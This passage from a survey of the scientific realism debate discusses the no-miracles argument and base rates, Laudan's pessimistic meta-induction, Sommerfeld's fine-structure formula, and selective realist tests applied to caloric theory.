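Suppose that 90% of true theories succeed, 10% of false theories succeed, and 30% of all theories succeed. The base rate of true theories is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. Out of 1,000 theories, 250 are true and 225 of those succeed, while 750 are false and 75 of those succeed. The probability that a successful theory is true is therefore 225/300 = 0.75. The realist has reached this conclusion without assuming a base rate, even though most theories in the field fail.

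The result changes a lot with the inputs. In each row of this table, true theories succeed 90% of the time.

| Success rate of false theories | Success rate of all theories | Base rate | Probability that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.025 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The most important factor is how far the overall success rate exceeds the success rate of false theories. If the overall rate is more than twice as high, a successful theory is more likely to be true than false. If it is only slightly higher, false theories could have produced nearly all the successes.

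The repair makes the argument valid, but the argument still relies heavily on f. To measure f directly, we would have to know which theories are false, which is what the two sides disagree about. A pessimist can accept the formula and argue from the historical record that f is high. Nyström grants that realists still have to defend their assumptions about t and f, and claims only that their reasoning is no longer fallacious.

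### Which theories to count

The formula also requires a decision about which theories belong to the population. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, points out that the base-rate objection treats a theory as a random draw from all theories. Doctors usually test people with symptoms, who are more likely to be ill, so a positive result is stronger evidence of illness than it would be in someone chosen at random. Scientists also choose carefully which theories to test, and Henderson takes the high success rate of science as evidence that their choices favour true theories. According to Nyström, both Dyck and the philosopher Florian Boge reply that we can't infer the size of the base rate from such a bias. Even if scientists' choices make true theories ten times as common among those tested, the base rate could have risen only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

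Worrall's point that accepted theories are bound to be successful also applies to r, so we can't measure r by looking at our best current theories. Dyck concludes that we need the success rate of all the theories scientists chose to test, including the forgotten failures. He adds that f is probably higher in this group than among theories in general, because scientists discard obviously bad ideas before testing them. A careful choice of theories can therefore raise r without helping the realist much, as the last row of the table shows.

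Devitt, in *The “No-Miracles Argument” Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, thinks this discussion concerns the wrong population. Realists make their claim only about well-established theories, those that scientists have tested thoroughly and now agree on. All of these are successful, whether true or false, so their false-positive rate is 100% and has no bearing on the argument. The share of true theories among them is a base rate, but realists do not neglect it, because they claim that it is high.

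Devitt compares the argument to one about chefs with three Michelin stars. Someone might propose that most of these chefs trained at certain elite schools and that this best explains their success. Nobody would accuse this person of forgetting how few chefs overall went to those schools.

Devitt is right that realists need not be making the mistake the doctors made. But in his population t and f are both 1, so the formula gives 0/0. When every member of a group is successful, success can't help us tell which members are true. We also couldn't tell whether the elite schools explain the chefs' success without knowing something about chefs who trained elsewhere. Devitt grants that the argument's conclusion needs more support than realists have given it. A conference abstract, *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022), similarly argues that people commit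 the fallacy only if they have access to the base rate, and that nobody does in this case. It concedes that a legitimate worry remains.

Even with a well-chosen population, the past success rate may not carry over to the next theory, a doubt Boge (2018) raises in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*. As Nyström reports, Boge imagines a group of somewhat successful weather forecasters in ancient Greece and asks whether we should expect the same success from a new forecaster just because she also talks about the weather. Nyström answers that if we know nothing else about her, we should treat her as a random member of the group. Anyone who knows how her methods differ from the others' should use that information, but it could count in her favour as easily as against her. People who start with different expectations will also come to agree about the success rate as more forecasters,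 or more theories, are tested. This is reasonable, but it helps little in a field that has tested only a handful of theories.

Boge's other challenge concerns fields where theories that contradict one another all succeed. In nuclear physics, for example, some models treat the particles in a nucleus as interacting strongly, while others treat their interaction as negligible. Suppose a field contains five equally large groups of theories, and no two theories from different groups can both be true. Then at most a fifth of the theories are true. But if half of all the theories succeed, and t is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the formula gives a base rate of 0.5.

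At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and Nyström argues that it is probably f. If we keep the other numbers and assume that at most a fifth of the theories are true, at least 40% of the false theories must succeed. A successful theory in that field then has at most a 36% chance of being true. The formula still holds, but a high success rate in such a field is no longer good evidence for realism.

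### Whether anyone can measure the rates

Dyck thinks estimating these rates from history may be the best hope of settling the debate, but he doubts that anyone can do it in a way both sides would accept. The wave theory of light shows the difficulty, because it raises one philosopher's estimate of the base rate and lowers another's. Cornelis Menke treats it as a case where the no-miracles argument works, because it had several striking successes and its rivals had none. Laudan counts it as false because there is no aether.

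The historical record is also incomplete, and Dyck notes that its gaps are not random. Failed theories are presumably more likely to be missing than successful ones, which would make r look too high. A small error in r could matter a great deal. With f at 0.1, lowering r from 0.3 to 0.12 reduces the probability of truth from 75% to 19%.

### Stable theories and their alternatives

We have evidence about a theory besides its success. In *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, Sprenger (2015) also uses the fact that some theories have gone for decades without major change. His argument concerns empirical adequacy, so even van Fraassen could accept its conclusion, and a realist would need a further argument to get from empirical adequacy to truth.

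Sprenger's model includes an unknown number of satisfactory alternatives to the current theory, some of which nobody has thought of. If there are three alternatives, the current theory has a one in four chance of being the adequate one. Having more alternatives makes it more likely that someone will find one and the theory will change. In the simplest version of the model, a successful theory with three alternatives also has a one in four chance of remaining stable. A long period of stability therefore suggests that there are few alternatives, which makes the current theory more likely to be adequate.

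Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the theory has no alternatives, and that however many alternatives are known to exist, there is always a 99% chance of another. Suppose also that adequate theories always succeed and that a quarter of inadequate ones do. The theory then starts with about a 5% chance of being adequate. Its success raises this to about 16%, and its stability raises it to about 68%. Most of the increase comes from stability, which the usual no-miracles argument doesn't mention.

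That result depends on scientists being willing to replace a theory when they find a good alternative. If they are very conservative, theories stay stable whether or not they are adequate. Sprenger got similar results when he made the scientists in the model somewhat more reluctant to change their minds, but with extreme reluctance most of the benefit disappeared. A theory can also look more stable than it is. Biologists have kept the principle of natural selection, for example, while arguing about what "fitness" and "natural selection" mean.

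Sprenger concludes that the no-miracles argument can be strong in a stable discipline with few alternatives and weak in one where theories keep changing. Magnus and Callender go further and recommend replacing general arguments about science with arguments about particular things, such as atoms. Base rates can matter in those arguments too, but scientists can often measure them. When physicists searched for the W particle, which plays a part in radioactive decay, they had to consider how often other processes would produce similar-looking events in their detectors, which they could estimate from well-tested theories of those processes.

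## The pessimistic meta-induction

In 1900 Henri Poincaré told a congress of physicists in Paris that the public had noticed how quickly scientific theories come and go, saw "ruins accumulated on ruins", and expected the current theories to collapse too. Poincaré thought they had overlooked that equations often outlive the theories they come from. In 1978 Putnam restated the worry in terms of reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. If none of the theoretical terms that scientists used fifty or more years ago referred to anything real, then probably none of today's do either.

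Putnam thought this conclusion would be disastrous and looked for a way to avoid it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains, he proposed that a term like "electricity" refers to whatever causes the effects that people introduced it to explain. Scientists with very different theories of electricity can then be talking about the same thing. But this makes it too easy for a term to refer to something, since almost any effect has some cause.

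### Laudan's argument

Most later versions of the pessimistic meta-induction draw on Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Laudan attacked a set of claims that he found in Putnam, Boyd and William Newton-Smith, though he doubted that any one realist held all of them. On this view, theories in mature sciences are approximately true and get truer over time, and their central terms refer to real things. New theories keep the laws of old ones as limiting cases and explain why the old ones worked. Together, these claims are supposed to be the best explanation of the success of science. These realists presented their view as an empirical hypothesis, so Laudan tested it against history.

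He first asked whether theories about real things tend to succeed. In the eighteenth century, the atomic theory did so badly that most chemists gave it up for a theory of "affinities" between substances. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move failed for some thirty years, until geologists accepted a heavily modified version in the 1960s. Atoms and moving continents are real, but a theory about real things can still be mostly false.

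Laudan then asked whether successful theories tend to be about real things. In the 1830s and 1840s, physicists explained many phenomena with invisible fluids. They used an electrical fluid to explain the attraction between charged bodies, a fluid called caloric to explain heat conduction, and the aether to explain reflection, refraction and polarisation. The aether theory also predicted the bright spot in the shadow of a disc, of which Laudan wrote: "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!" He considered the atomic theory of the same period a dismal failure by comparison.

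His next premise is that a theory can't be approximately true if its central terms don't refer. If there were no genes, for example, no theory of genes would be close to the truth. Every successful theory about something that doesn't exist is then a case of success without approximate truth, and Laudan listed a dozen. They include:

- the crystalline spheres that were supposed to carry the planets
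- the medical theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids
- phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from things as they burn
- the vital forces of early physiology
- the geologists' worldwide flood
- caloric and the aether

Laudan said he could extend his list of successful theories about things that don't exist "ad nauseam". He estimated that there were six of these for every successful theory about real things, but this was only a guess.

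Realists can reply that medieval medicine was not a mature science. Laudan answered that the aether theories belonged to nineteenth-century mathematical physics, which is as mature as any science, and that realists had promised to explain why science in general succeeds. He also gave examples that do not require a theory's terms to fail to refer. Between about 1920 and 1960, geologists had successful theories about continents, which do exist, but most of them believed that continents never move sideways.

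The premise about reference is the easiest to resist, because a theory might be wrong about what light is but still right about how it behaves. Laudan's conclusion was also more modest than his title suggests. He said that realists had not yet shown that truth explains success, but that nothing in his paper ruled out realism in principle.

### Three ways to use the list

The list is most familiar as the basis for an induction that because most successful theories of the past were false, most successful theories of the present are probably false too. Lyons notes that Laudan endorsed this inference in works of 1977 and 1983, though it is not among the numbered conclusions of the 1981 paper. One problem is that nobody has said how to count theories, such as whether the aether is one theory or several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the induction ignores whatever evidence scientists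 now have for particular theories. If the record alone made general relativity probably false, physicists would have no reason to keep testing it. Lewis's base-rate argument also shows that most successful theories could be false even if success were a good test of truth.

Psillos reads Laudan's argument as a reductio, which starts from an opponent's view and draws an unwelcome conclusion from it. Suppose that today's successful theories are close to the truth. Then caloric and the aether do not exist, so the theories about them were not close to the truth, even though they were successful. So success is no sign of truth, and the realist has lost the reason for the original supposition. This version does not conclude that any present theory is false, and it does not require the pessimist to know what the world is like. Its weak point is the step from some successful theories being false to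 success being no sign of truth. A smoke alarm that sometimes goes off when someone burns toast is still a sign of fire. Realists can also deny that the old theories were wholly wrong, as Psillos does.

Lyons prefers to treat the list as a set of counterexamples to the realist's hypothesis that successful theories are approximately true. Some successful theories are not even approximately true, so the hypothesis is false. This version avoids every complaint about small or biased samples, because one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. It also doesn't require us to say which theories are false, because when two successful theories contradict each other, at least one of them must be false.

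Realists can reply that they never claimed that all successful theories are approximately true. Moti Mizrahi compares success to flight, which is characteristic of birds even though kiwis cannot fly. Lyons answers that a realist who says only that successful theories are usually true has conceded that some "miracles" happen. He also argues that there is better evidence that successful theories are usually not even approximately true, because every theory on the list fits that hypothesis, whereas the realist cannot identify a single successful theory that is approximately true without assuming realism. The first point is fair and rules out the strongest form of the no-miracles argument. The second is less convincing, because a list made up only of false theories cannot show how common they are among successful theories. We would need a count of all successful theories to know that.

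### False theories with novel successes

Realists responded to Laudan by relying on novel success, the successful prediction of facts that a theory wasn't built to fit. Many of the theories on his list mainly explained things people already knew, which a theory can do because its inventors designed it to. According to Vickers's *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, requiring novel success made most of Laudan's twelve examples irrelevant, though philosophers still argue about phlogiston, caloric and the aether.

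Critics then looked for false theories that had made novel predictions. Timothy Lyons published a list of thirteen in 2002, and Peter Vickers later compiled an overlapping list of twenty. Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston, correctly predicted that heating a calx (the powder left when a metal burns) in what we now call hydrogen would turn it back into metal. In 1811 the anatomist Johann Meckel, who thought a vital force steers the growth of embryos, predicted that early human embryos would have gill slits. Observers found them in the late 1820s.

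A stranger case is the Titius–Bode law from the 1760s. It sets the Earth's distance from the Sun at 10 and gives the distances of the planets from Venus outwards as 4 + 3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on, but no planet at n = 3. For n = 6 the rule gives 196, and when William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, its distance was about 192. But the rule gives 388 for the next planet, Neptune, and the true figure is about 301, so the success with Uranus looks like luck.

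Some novel successes are too easy to count for much. In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, that Venus had nearly hit the Earth a few thousand years ago, and that it must therefore still be hot. Venus is very hot, and most scientists at the time had expected it to be cold. But Vickers points out that any temperature above about 50°C would have counted as a success. He concludes that novelty isn't enough and that realists should adjust their confidence to how impressive a prediction is.

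The new lists are not unbiased samples of failed theories either. Lyons's list includes Newton's mechanics, which most realists would call approximately true. Vickers presents his twenty cases only as ones that a realist has to address, not as refutations. The case that worried realists most was a formula for the light hydrogen emits.

### Sommerfeld's formula

Glowing hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, called spectral lines. An atom produces a line when it drops from one energy level to a lower one, and the difference in energy fixes the wavelength. In 1913 Niels Bohr calculated the main levels by supposing that the electron circles the nucleus in one of a limited set of orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. But his model did not explain the finer structure of the lines. Albert Michelson had found in 1887 that hydrogen's bright red line is two lines very close together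 (Suslov 2024, *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*).

Arnold Sommerfeld accounted for this in 1916 by allowing the orbits to be ellipses. A second whole number, k, which runs from 1 to n, measures the electron's angular momentum, and so fixes the shape of the orbit. The orbit is a circle when k = n and a longer, thinner ellipse when k is smaller. In ordinary mechanics, the shape makes no difference, because all orbits with the same n have the same energy. But Sommerfeld also used relativity, in which a fast-moving electron behaves as if it were heavier. An electron in a thin ellipse passes close to the nucleus at high speed, so its energy differs slightly from that of an electron in a circle. He found that the energy is:

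E = mc² / √(1 + α² / (n − k + √(k² − α²))²)

Here m is the mass of the electron, c is the speed of light, and α is a constant of about 1/137 that measures the strength of the electric force. For n = 2, the formula gives two levels, one for k = 1 and one for k = 2. They differ by about 0.000045 electronvolts, while removing the electron from either level takes about 3.4 electronvolts. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a course in quantum mechanics, calculates that this difference splits the red line, at a wavelength of 656 nanometres, by about 0.016 nanometres.

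Physicists later abandoned almost everything in Sommerfeld's picture of the atom. In quantum mechanics, an electron does not travel along an orbit. It also has spin, a built-in angular momentum that Sommerfeld did not know about, and textbooks now attribute the splitting of the lines to the interaction between an electron's spin and its motion. In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that combines quantum mechanics with relativity and includes spin. When physicists solved it for hydrogen, they got exactly Sommerfeld's formula, with k now standing for the total angular momentum, including spin, plus a half.

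Before Dirac, Erwin Schrödinger tried a relativistic wave equation that had no orbits but left out spin. It was better physics than Sommerfeld's ellipses but gave a worse answer, which makes Sommerfeld's success look even stranger. According to *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025), Sommerfeld's total splitting for n = 2 agrees with experiment, while Schrödinger's equation gives a splitting 8/3 times as large.

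Werner Heisenberg called the agreement between Sommerfeld's and Dirac's results a miracle. Ralph Kronig called it "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". *Sommerfeld's Miracle*, a short account by Vickers for general readers, compares it to predicting the time and place of the next solar eclipse perfectly from a completely false model.

Sommerfeld's theory had problems that a realist might cite to play down its success. His formula gives the energy levels but doesn't predict which jumps between them an atom will make. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, reports that physicists tried six sets of rules for this between 1916 and 1926 and that none matched every observation. The theory also had trouble with magnetic fields and heavier atoms. Even Dirac's levels are slightly off, because of a small effect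 called the Lamb shift that physicists explained later. But most physicists of the time thought the successes far outweighed the problems, and as late as 1925 Heisenberg wrote that the hydrogen atom was "in good shape". Vickers therefore thinks a realist in those years should have believed at least part of the theory.

### Why the formula came out right

Many physicists think that Sommerfeld made two errors, ignoring the electron's wave nature and its spin, and that these happened to cancel. Schrödinger's failed equation shows roughly how. *The Dirac equation* (2025), a history of the subject, notes that Schrödinger got k − ½ where Sommerfeld had k, and n − k + ½ where Sommerfeld had n − k. Treating the electron as a wave shifts the whole numbers by a half, and including spin shifts them by another half, which makes them whole again. In 2003 Stefan Keppeler worked through the calculation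 in detail and concluded that the cancellation was an accident.

Lawrence Biedenharn argued in 1983 that the agreement came from a mathematical symmetry in the problem, not from luck, and that wave mechanics by itself makes no difference to the answer. Vickers objects that Biedenharn showed this only for the simpler, non-relativistic problem. Schrödinger's result supports the objection, since his equation added waves without spin to the relativistic problem and the answer changed.

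A 1932 result of Wolfgang Pauli's seems more helpful to the realist. *Dirac's fine-structure formula for an "abnormally high" nuclear charge* describes how Pauli worked out what Dirac's equation implies when the electron's wavelength is very short. He recovered the orbits Sommerfeld had used, which are those of an ordinary relativistic particle without spin. He also found that wave effects and spin effects are about the same size, so anyone who ignores one should ignore the other. This helps explain why Sommerfeld, who left out both, did better than Schrödinger, who left out only spin. It does not explain everything, because an approximation normally leaves a small error and Sommerfeld's left none.

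In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* Vickers thought it almost certainly impossible to explain Sommerfeld's success by the truth of his assumptions, but in the 2018 paper he argues that the old and new theories share enough mathematical structure for a realist explanation. He starts with Bohr's main energy levels, where relativity and spin play no part. Schrödinger's equation for this problem is an equation of classical mechanics with one extra term, and leaving out that term does not change the levels. Vickers then tests directly whether errors cancelled by putting the missing halves into the old derivation. He gets the same levels, so leaving out the halves cannot have cancelled another mistake.

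That is a good argument about Bohr's levels, but it does not apply directly to the fine structure. The halves drop out of Bohr's levels because those levels depend only on n. Sommerfeld's levels also depend on k, so the halves matter there, and the realist has to show that waves and spin together leave the relevant structure intact. Vickers argues that they do. Pauli's result gives this some support and makes pure luck hard to believe. But even if Vickers is right, a physicist in 1920 who took the success to show that electrons follow elliptical orbits was wrong, even though the prediction was novel, precise and later confirmed by a better theory.

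Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, describes another case, where each error is easier to check separately. Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. A metal's heat conductivity divided by its electrical conductivity and its temperature is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ (in watt-ohms per kelvin squared) for nearly all metals. In 1900 Paul Drude explained this by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls, and his theory gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Pizzochero counts this as a novel success because Drude did not use the measured conductivities to build the theory.

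The ratio depends on the electrons' squared speed multiplied by their heat capacity, the energy needed to warm them by one degree. Drude's value for the squared speed was about a hundred times too small, and his heat capacity was about a hundred times too large. A quantum theory from 1928, also by Sommerfeld, corrects both and gives 2.44 × 10⁻⁸. If we correct only the speed, the prediction becomes dozens of times too large. The theory would then contain more truth but predict much less well, a possibility that Laudan had said realists never ruled out.

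Pizzochero's description of the cancellation as purely accidental seems too strong. In both theories, the product of squared speed and heat capacity is nk²T/m times a fixed number, where n is the density of electrons, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and m is the electron's mass. The number is 4.5 in Drude's theory and about 9.9 in Sommerfeld's. The errors therefore cancel in the same way for every metal and at all ordinary temperatures, which would be odd if it were only luck. In both theories, the same electrons carry both heat and charge, which may be why both came out nearly right. Still, Drude's success was not evidence that electrons behave like tiny balls.

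### Whether the sample is fair

These cases show that false theories can have impressive successes, but not how often they do. Mizrahi tried to find out by collecting 124 things called theories from various sources and picking 40 at random. Of those 40, scientists now accept 29 (72%), have abandoned 6 (15%) and are still debating 5 (12%). He argued that if the history of science were a graveyard of theories, a random sample would contain many more abandoned ones.

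Sampling theories is better than choosing examples to make a point, but Mizrahi's sample measures whether scientists accept a theory, not whether it is true. A similar survey in 1850 would have counted the aether among the accepted theories. Dyck's worry that failed theories are missing from the record applies here too. The sample is evidence against the claim that most known theories have been abandoned, but it is little evidence of how many currently accepted theories will survive.

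Ludwig Fahrbach objected in 2011 that the pessimist's examples are old, and estimated that they come from the first 5% of all scientific work. The numbers of scientists and published papers have doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. With a doubling time of 20 years, only a sixteenth of all work so far is more than 80 years old. Fahrbach also claimed that the most successful theories of the last 50 to 80 years have hardly changed, and concluded that we should expect them to last.

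Florian Müller doubts that the number of papers is a good measure of progress, because basic results come more easily than later refinements. It is also easier to publish now than it was in the seventeenth century. K. Brad Wray replies more directly that people could have used Fahrbach's argument in the past and been wrong. When a quantity doubles every 20 years, most of it is always recent. In 1950 someone could have dismissed everything before 1890 as a small, unrepresentative sample, and in 1890 someone could have said the same about everything before 1830. But scientists later gave up theories from both periods.

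Psillos objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Wray's argument assumes science has always been equally far from the truth. If science has been getting closer, scientists today are more justified in expecting their theories to last than scientists in 1890 were. On Wray's reasoning, general relativity would be as likely to be abandoned as Aristotle's crystalline spheres were, which Psillos finds absurd given the evidence for relativity.

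Psillos is right that the evidence for relativity is far better. But in 1890 the evidence for the aether was also far better than the evidence for the spheres had ever been, and physicists still gave up the aether within a few decades. A stronger reply to Wray is that his parallel is inexact. Fahrbach's argument requires a long period of stability as well as rapid growth, and a physicist in 1950 could not have pointed to one, because relativity and quantum theory had both arrived in the previous fifty years. Someone in 1890 would have had to explain away the loss of caloric and the arrival of Darwin's theory. The stability Fahrbach describes may therefore be new, but it has lasted only a few generations, while Newton's mechanics was secure for about two hundred years.

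### Theories nobody has thought of

In 2006 P. Kyle Stanford shifted the argument from theories to the people who invent them. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals. This works only if the true theory is among those they consider. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence at least as well as the theory they accepted, some of which later scientists adopted. He expects our present theories to have such alternatives too.

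One of his cases is Darwin's theory of inheritance. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. He did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, without the parent's body sending anything back. Better observations alone would not have corrected the theory, because he also needed to think of this alternative.

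This argument doesn't depend on a ratio of false theories to true ones, and it applies even to theories with excellent evidence. Fahrbach's figures bear on it less directly, since having more scientists doesn't help if they all overlook the same idea. But it should help somewhat, because many more people are now looking for alternatives and can make a career by finding one. Devitt also argues that scientists have become much better at finding out about unobservable things, and that over time more of the entities they proposed have turned out to exist. And if Sprenger's model is right, a theory that stays unchanged for decades probably has few good alternatives, provided that scientists are willing to replace it.

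The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the argument works only together with the older induction. An alternative that nobody has thought of threatens realism only if it differs radically from the theory it would replace. General relativity was an unconceived alternative to Newton's theory of gravity for about two centuries. A physicist in 1800 who believed that planets attract one another with a force that falls off as the square of the distance was nearly right about how planets move. If she also believed that the force acts instantly across empty space, she was wrong, and nothing in the success of Newton's theory indicated the error.

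## Selective realism and which parts of a theory success supports

Selective realists separate the right parts of the theories on Laudan's list from the wrong ones, as we can with Newton's theory of gravity. They hold that success supports only some parts of a theory, such as those that produced the success. If later scientists kept those parts, the pessimist's examples do not show that success is a poor guide to truth.

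Psillos calls this strategy "divide and rule". In his account, the realist first works out which parts of an old theory its successes depended on, and then shows that later theories kept those parts. The order matters because a realist who starts with the parts that survived, and assumes that the successes depended on them, will never find a case where the strategy fails.

### Working parts and idle parts

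In 1993 Philip Kitcher distinguished working posits, which scientists use to explain and predict things, from presuppositional posits, which apparently have to exist if those explanations are to be true. Augustin Fresnel used his wave theory to calculate where light would be bright or dark by adding up waves that had travelled by different paths, so the waves were working posits. He also assumed that waves need something to travel in, which he took to be the aether, but he could do the calculation without knowing what the aether was like. On Kitcher's view, the success therefore supports the waves and not the aether.

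Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that Kitcher's distinction does not separate the aether from things that realists want to keep, such as genes. Genes turned out to exist, but a geneticist in 1910 could calculate how many of a plant's offspring would have white flowers without knowing what genes were like, much as Fresnel could calculate how light behaves without knowing what the aether was like.

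Psillos proposed a more exact test in 1999. Suppose that scientists derive a novel prediction P from a hypothesis H, some other hypotheses H′, and auxiliary assumptions A, such as earlier measurements. H is indispensable to the prediction if:

1. H, H′ and A together entail P.
2. H′ and A do not entail P without H.
3. No other available hypothesis could replace H. A replacement has to be consistent with H′ and A, entail P together with them, not be ad hoc, and be potentially explanatory.

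In the prediction of Neptune, for example, H is Newton's law of gravity, H′ is his laws of motion, and A includes the observed positions of Uranus and the masses of the known planets. Astronomers used these together to predict an unseen planet in a particular part of the sky, so the case meets condition 1. It also meets condition 2, because the laws of motion describe how a planet responds to a force but not how strongly one planet pulls another.

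Condition 3 needs its restrictions because anyone can invent a replacement. For example, the statement "if Uranus moves as it does, there is a planet over there" gives the same prediction as the law of gravity. Psillos rules this out as ad hoc, since a person would already have to know the prediction to write it into the hypothesis.

### Lyons's objection and a weaker test

Lyons (2009), in *Criteria for Attributing Predictive Responsibility in the Scientific Realism Debate*, finds condition 3 too vague to use. Psillos does not make clear whether a replacement has to be available when scientists make the prediction, when they confirm it, or at any later time. He also leaves open what "potentially explanatory" means and whether H′ and A have to be indispensable too.

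The restrictions also exclude some of the best rivals in the history of science. Einstein's theory of gravity contradicts several of the assumptions that went with Newton's, such as that space obeys Euclid's geometry. It is therefore inconsistent with H′ and A and would not count as a possible replacement for Newton's law. Copernicus's theory would not count as a replacement for Ptolemy's for the same reason. If even these theories do not qualify as rivals, almost any hypothesis will pass the test. But if Psillos drops the restrictions, no hypothesis will pass, because somebody can always invent a replacement.

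Lyons also thinks it doesn't matter whether rival assumptions would have led to the same prediction, just as a footballer who scores the winning goal deserves credit even if a substitute would have scored too. Lyons would therefore credit whatever assumptions scientists actually used to reach a prediction, which we can usually identify by reading their work.

This rule is clear, but Lyons argues that history refutes it. Kepler believed that planets come to rest unless something pushes them, and that the Sun spins and its rays push them along. He used these ideas to predict, correctly, that the Sun spins, but its spin does not drive the planets as he thought. Similarly, the astronomers who predicted Neptune relied on a force that acts instantly at a distance.

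In *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI*, Vickers (2017) concludes that an assumption can contribute to a derivation and still not deserve belief. Suppose an assumption H helps only because it entails a weaker claim H*, and H* would have been enough. The success then supports H* and gives no extra support to the rest of H. For example, the claim that the butler walked past would explain footprints in the snow, but the footprints are evidence only that somebody walked past.

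Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, replaces Psillos's condition 3 with the requirement that a hypothesis H is essential to a prediction only if no proper part of H would do instead. Alai imagines Newton claiming that a demigod inside every body pulls on the other demigods with a force of Gm₁m₂/r². This theory would have predicted everything that Newton's did, but the part about the force is enough for the predictions, so their success gives us no reason to believe in the demigods.

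A part has to be about the same subject as the whole. "It's April" entails "it's spring", which is a part of it. It also entails "it's April or the streets are wet", which is not a part because it is also about the streets. Without this restriction, we could make a part of any hypothesis by adding "or" and something irrelevant to it.

The new test avoids most of Lyons's complaints. Nobody has to decide which rivals were available or explanatory, and a part of H cannot contradict anything that H is consistent with. The test also gives plausible results in several historical cases that Alai and Vickers discuss.

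| What the scientist assumed | What he predicted | Weaker claim that was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mendeleev: an element's atomic weight determines its chemical properties | New elements | Something roughly proportional to atomic weight determines them (we now know it is atomic number) |
| Dalton: the first compound of two elements has one atom of each, the next has two of one and one of the other, and so on | The weights of one element that combine with a fixed weight of another are in ratios of small whole numbers | Atoms combine in whole numbers |
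| Bohr: an electron in an atom can follow only certain orbits | The spectral lines of ionised helium | An electron in an atom can have only certain energies |

Kepler's prediction that the Sun spins is a less convincing case. Alai suggests that Kepler needed only the claim that the solar system turns about the Sun's centre as a coherent but flexible disc, and that the Sun's spin is "already implicit" in this claim. But planets could circle a Sun that does not spin. The claim implies the spin only if we count the Sun as part of the disc, and in that case we have included the prediction in the claim.

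According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dean Peters objects that the test also leaves out how theories unify different phenomena. Predicting the tides requires only a law of gravity for the Earth, the Moon, the Sun and the sea, and predicting Neptune requires only a law for the Sun and planets. No single prediction requires a universal law, so the test may support only a collection of local laws. Yet one good reason to believe Newton's law is that the same formula works in all these cases.

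### The caloric theory of heat

Much of the debate about selective realism concerns the caloric theory, which physicists abandoned in the middle of the nineteenth century. In Antoine Lavoisier's version, heat is a weightless fluid called caloric, whose particles repel one another and attract the particles of ordinary matter. The total amount of caloric never changes. *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012) describes some of the theory's successes. The theory explained why things expand when heated, since the added caloric pushes their particles apart. It also explained Joseph Black's discovery that melting ice takes in heat without getting warmer. Black proposed that the caloric combines with the water in a "latent" form that does not affect a thermometer.

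A more impressive success concerns the speed of sound. Newton had calculated that sound travels at √(p/ρ), where p is the pressure of the air and ρ is its density. For air at 0°C this gives about 280 metres per second, but the true speed is about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that a sound wave compresses the air too quickly for heat to escape. The compressed air gets warmer and pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster. His corrected formula is √(γp/ρ), where γ is the heat needed to warm a given amount of air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. For air γ is about 1.4, which gives 331 metres per second.

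Laplace thought that compression squeezes latent caloric out of air, as we squeeze water out of a sponge. Psillos argues that the calculation doesn't depend on this idea. Alai agrees and replaces it with the weaker claim that compression releases latent heat, "whatever be the nature of heat". This claim is also false by modern standards. Compressing air does work on it, which gives its molecules more energy, and no hidden heat comes out. The realist has to weaken the claim again, to something like "air gets warmer when we compress it quickly". This is true and is enough for Laplace's purpose, but anyone can check it with a bicycle pump, without relying on the theory's success.

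The same thing happens with the theory's prediction that all gases expand at the same rate when heated. Alai lists six false claims about caloric that led to this prediction and rewrites each one without mentioning caloric. Two of the rewritten claims are that heat involves repulsive forces between particles and that these forces make gases elastic. But in the kinetic theory, which replaced the caloric theory, gas pressure comes from fast molecules hitting the walls of the container. The molecules of an ideal gas do not repel one another, so these two claims are also false.

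A realist could discount this success instead. The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell complained that Laplace's theory of gases had no unexpected confirmation and needed many assumptions for the few laws it explained. Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound is harder to discount, because the value of γ came from separate experiments on heat.

Chang (2003) argues in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that beliefs about the properties of caloric, which scientists later rejected, were central to the theory's successes. For Laplace's contemporaries, the release of caloric was the only explanation of why compressed air gets warm. Alai accepts this history but replies that they thought caloric was necessary only because they wrongly assumed that a body cannot contain hidden heat unless heat is a substance. So the question is whether to credit the ideas that led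 scientists to the prediction or only the minimal assumptions they could have used to derive it. Alai is right that only the minimal assumptions are needed to explain the success. But Chang, as Votsis and Schurz report, thinks that only a description of the phenomena survived from the caloric theory, and van Fraassen could accept that too.

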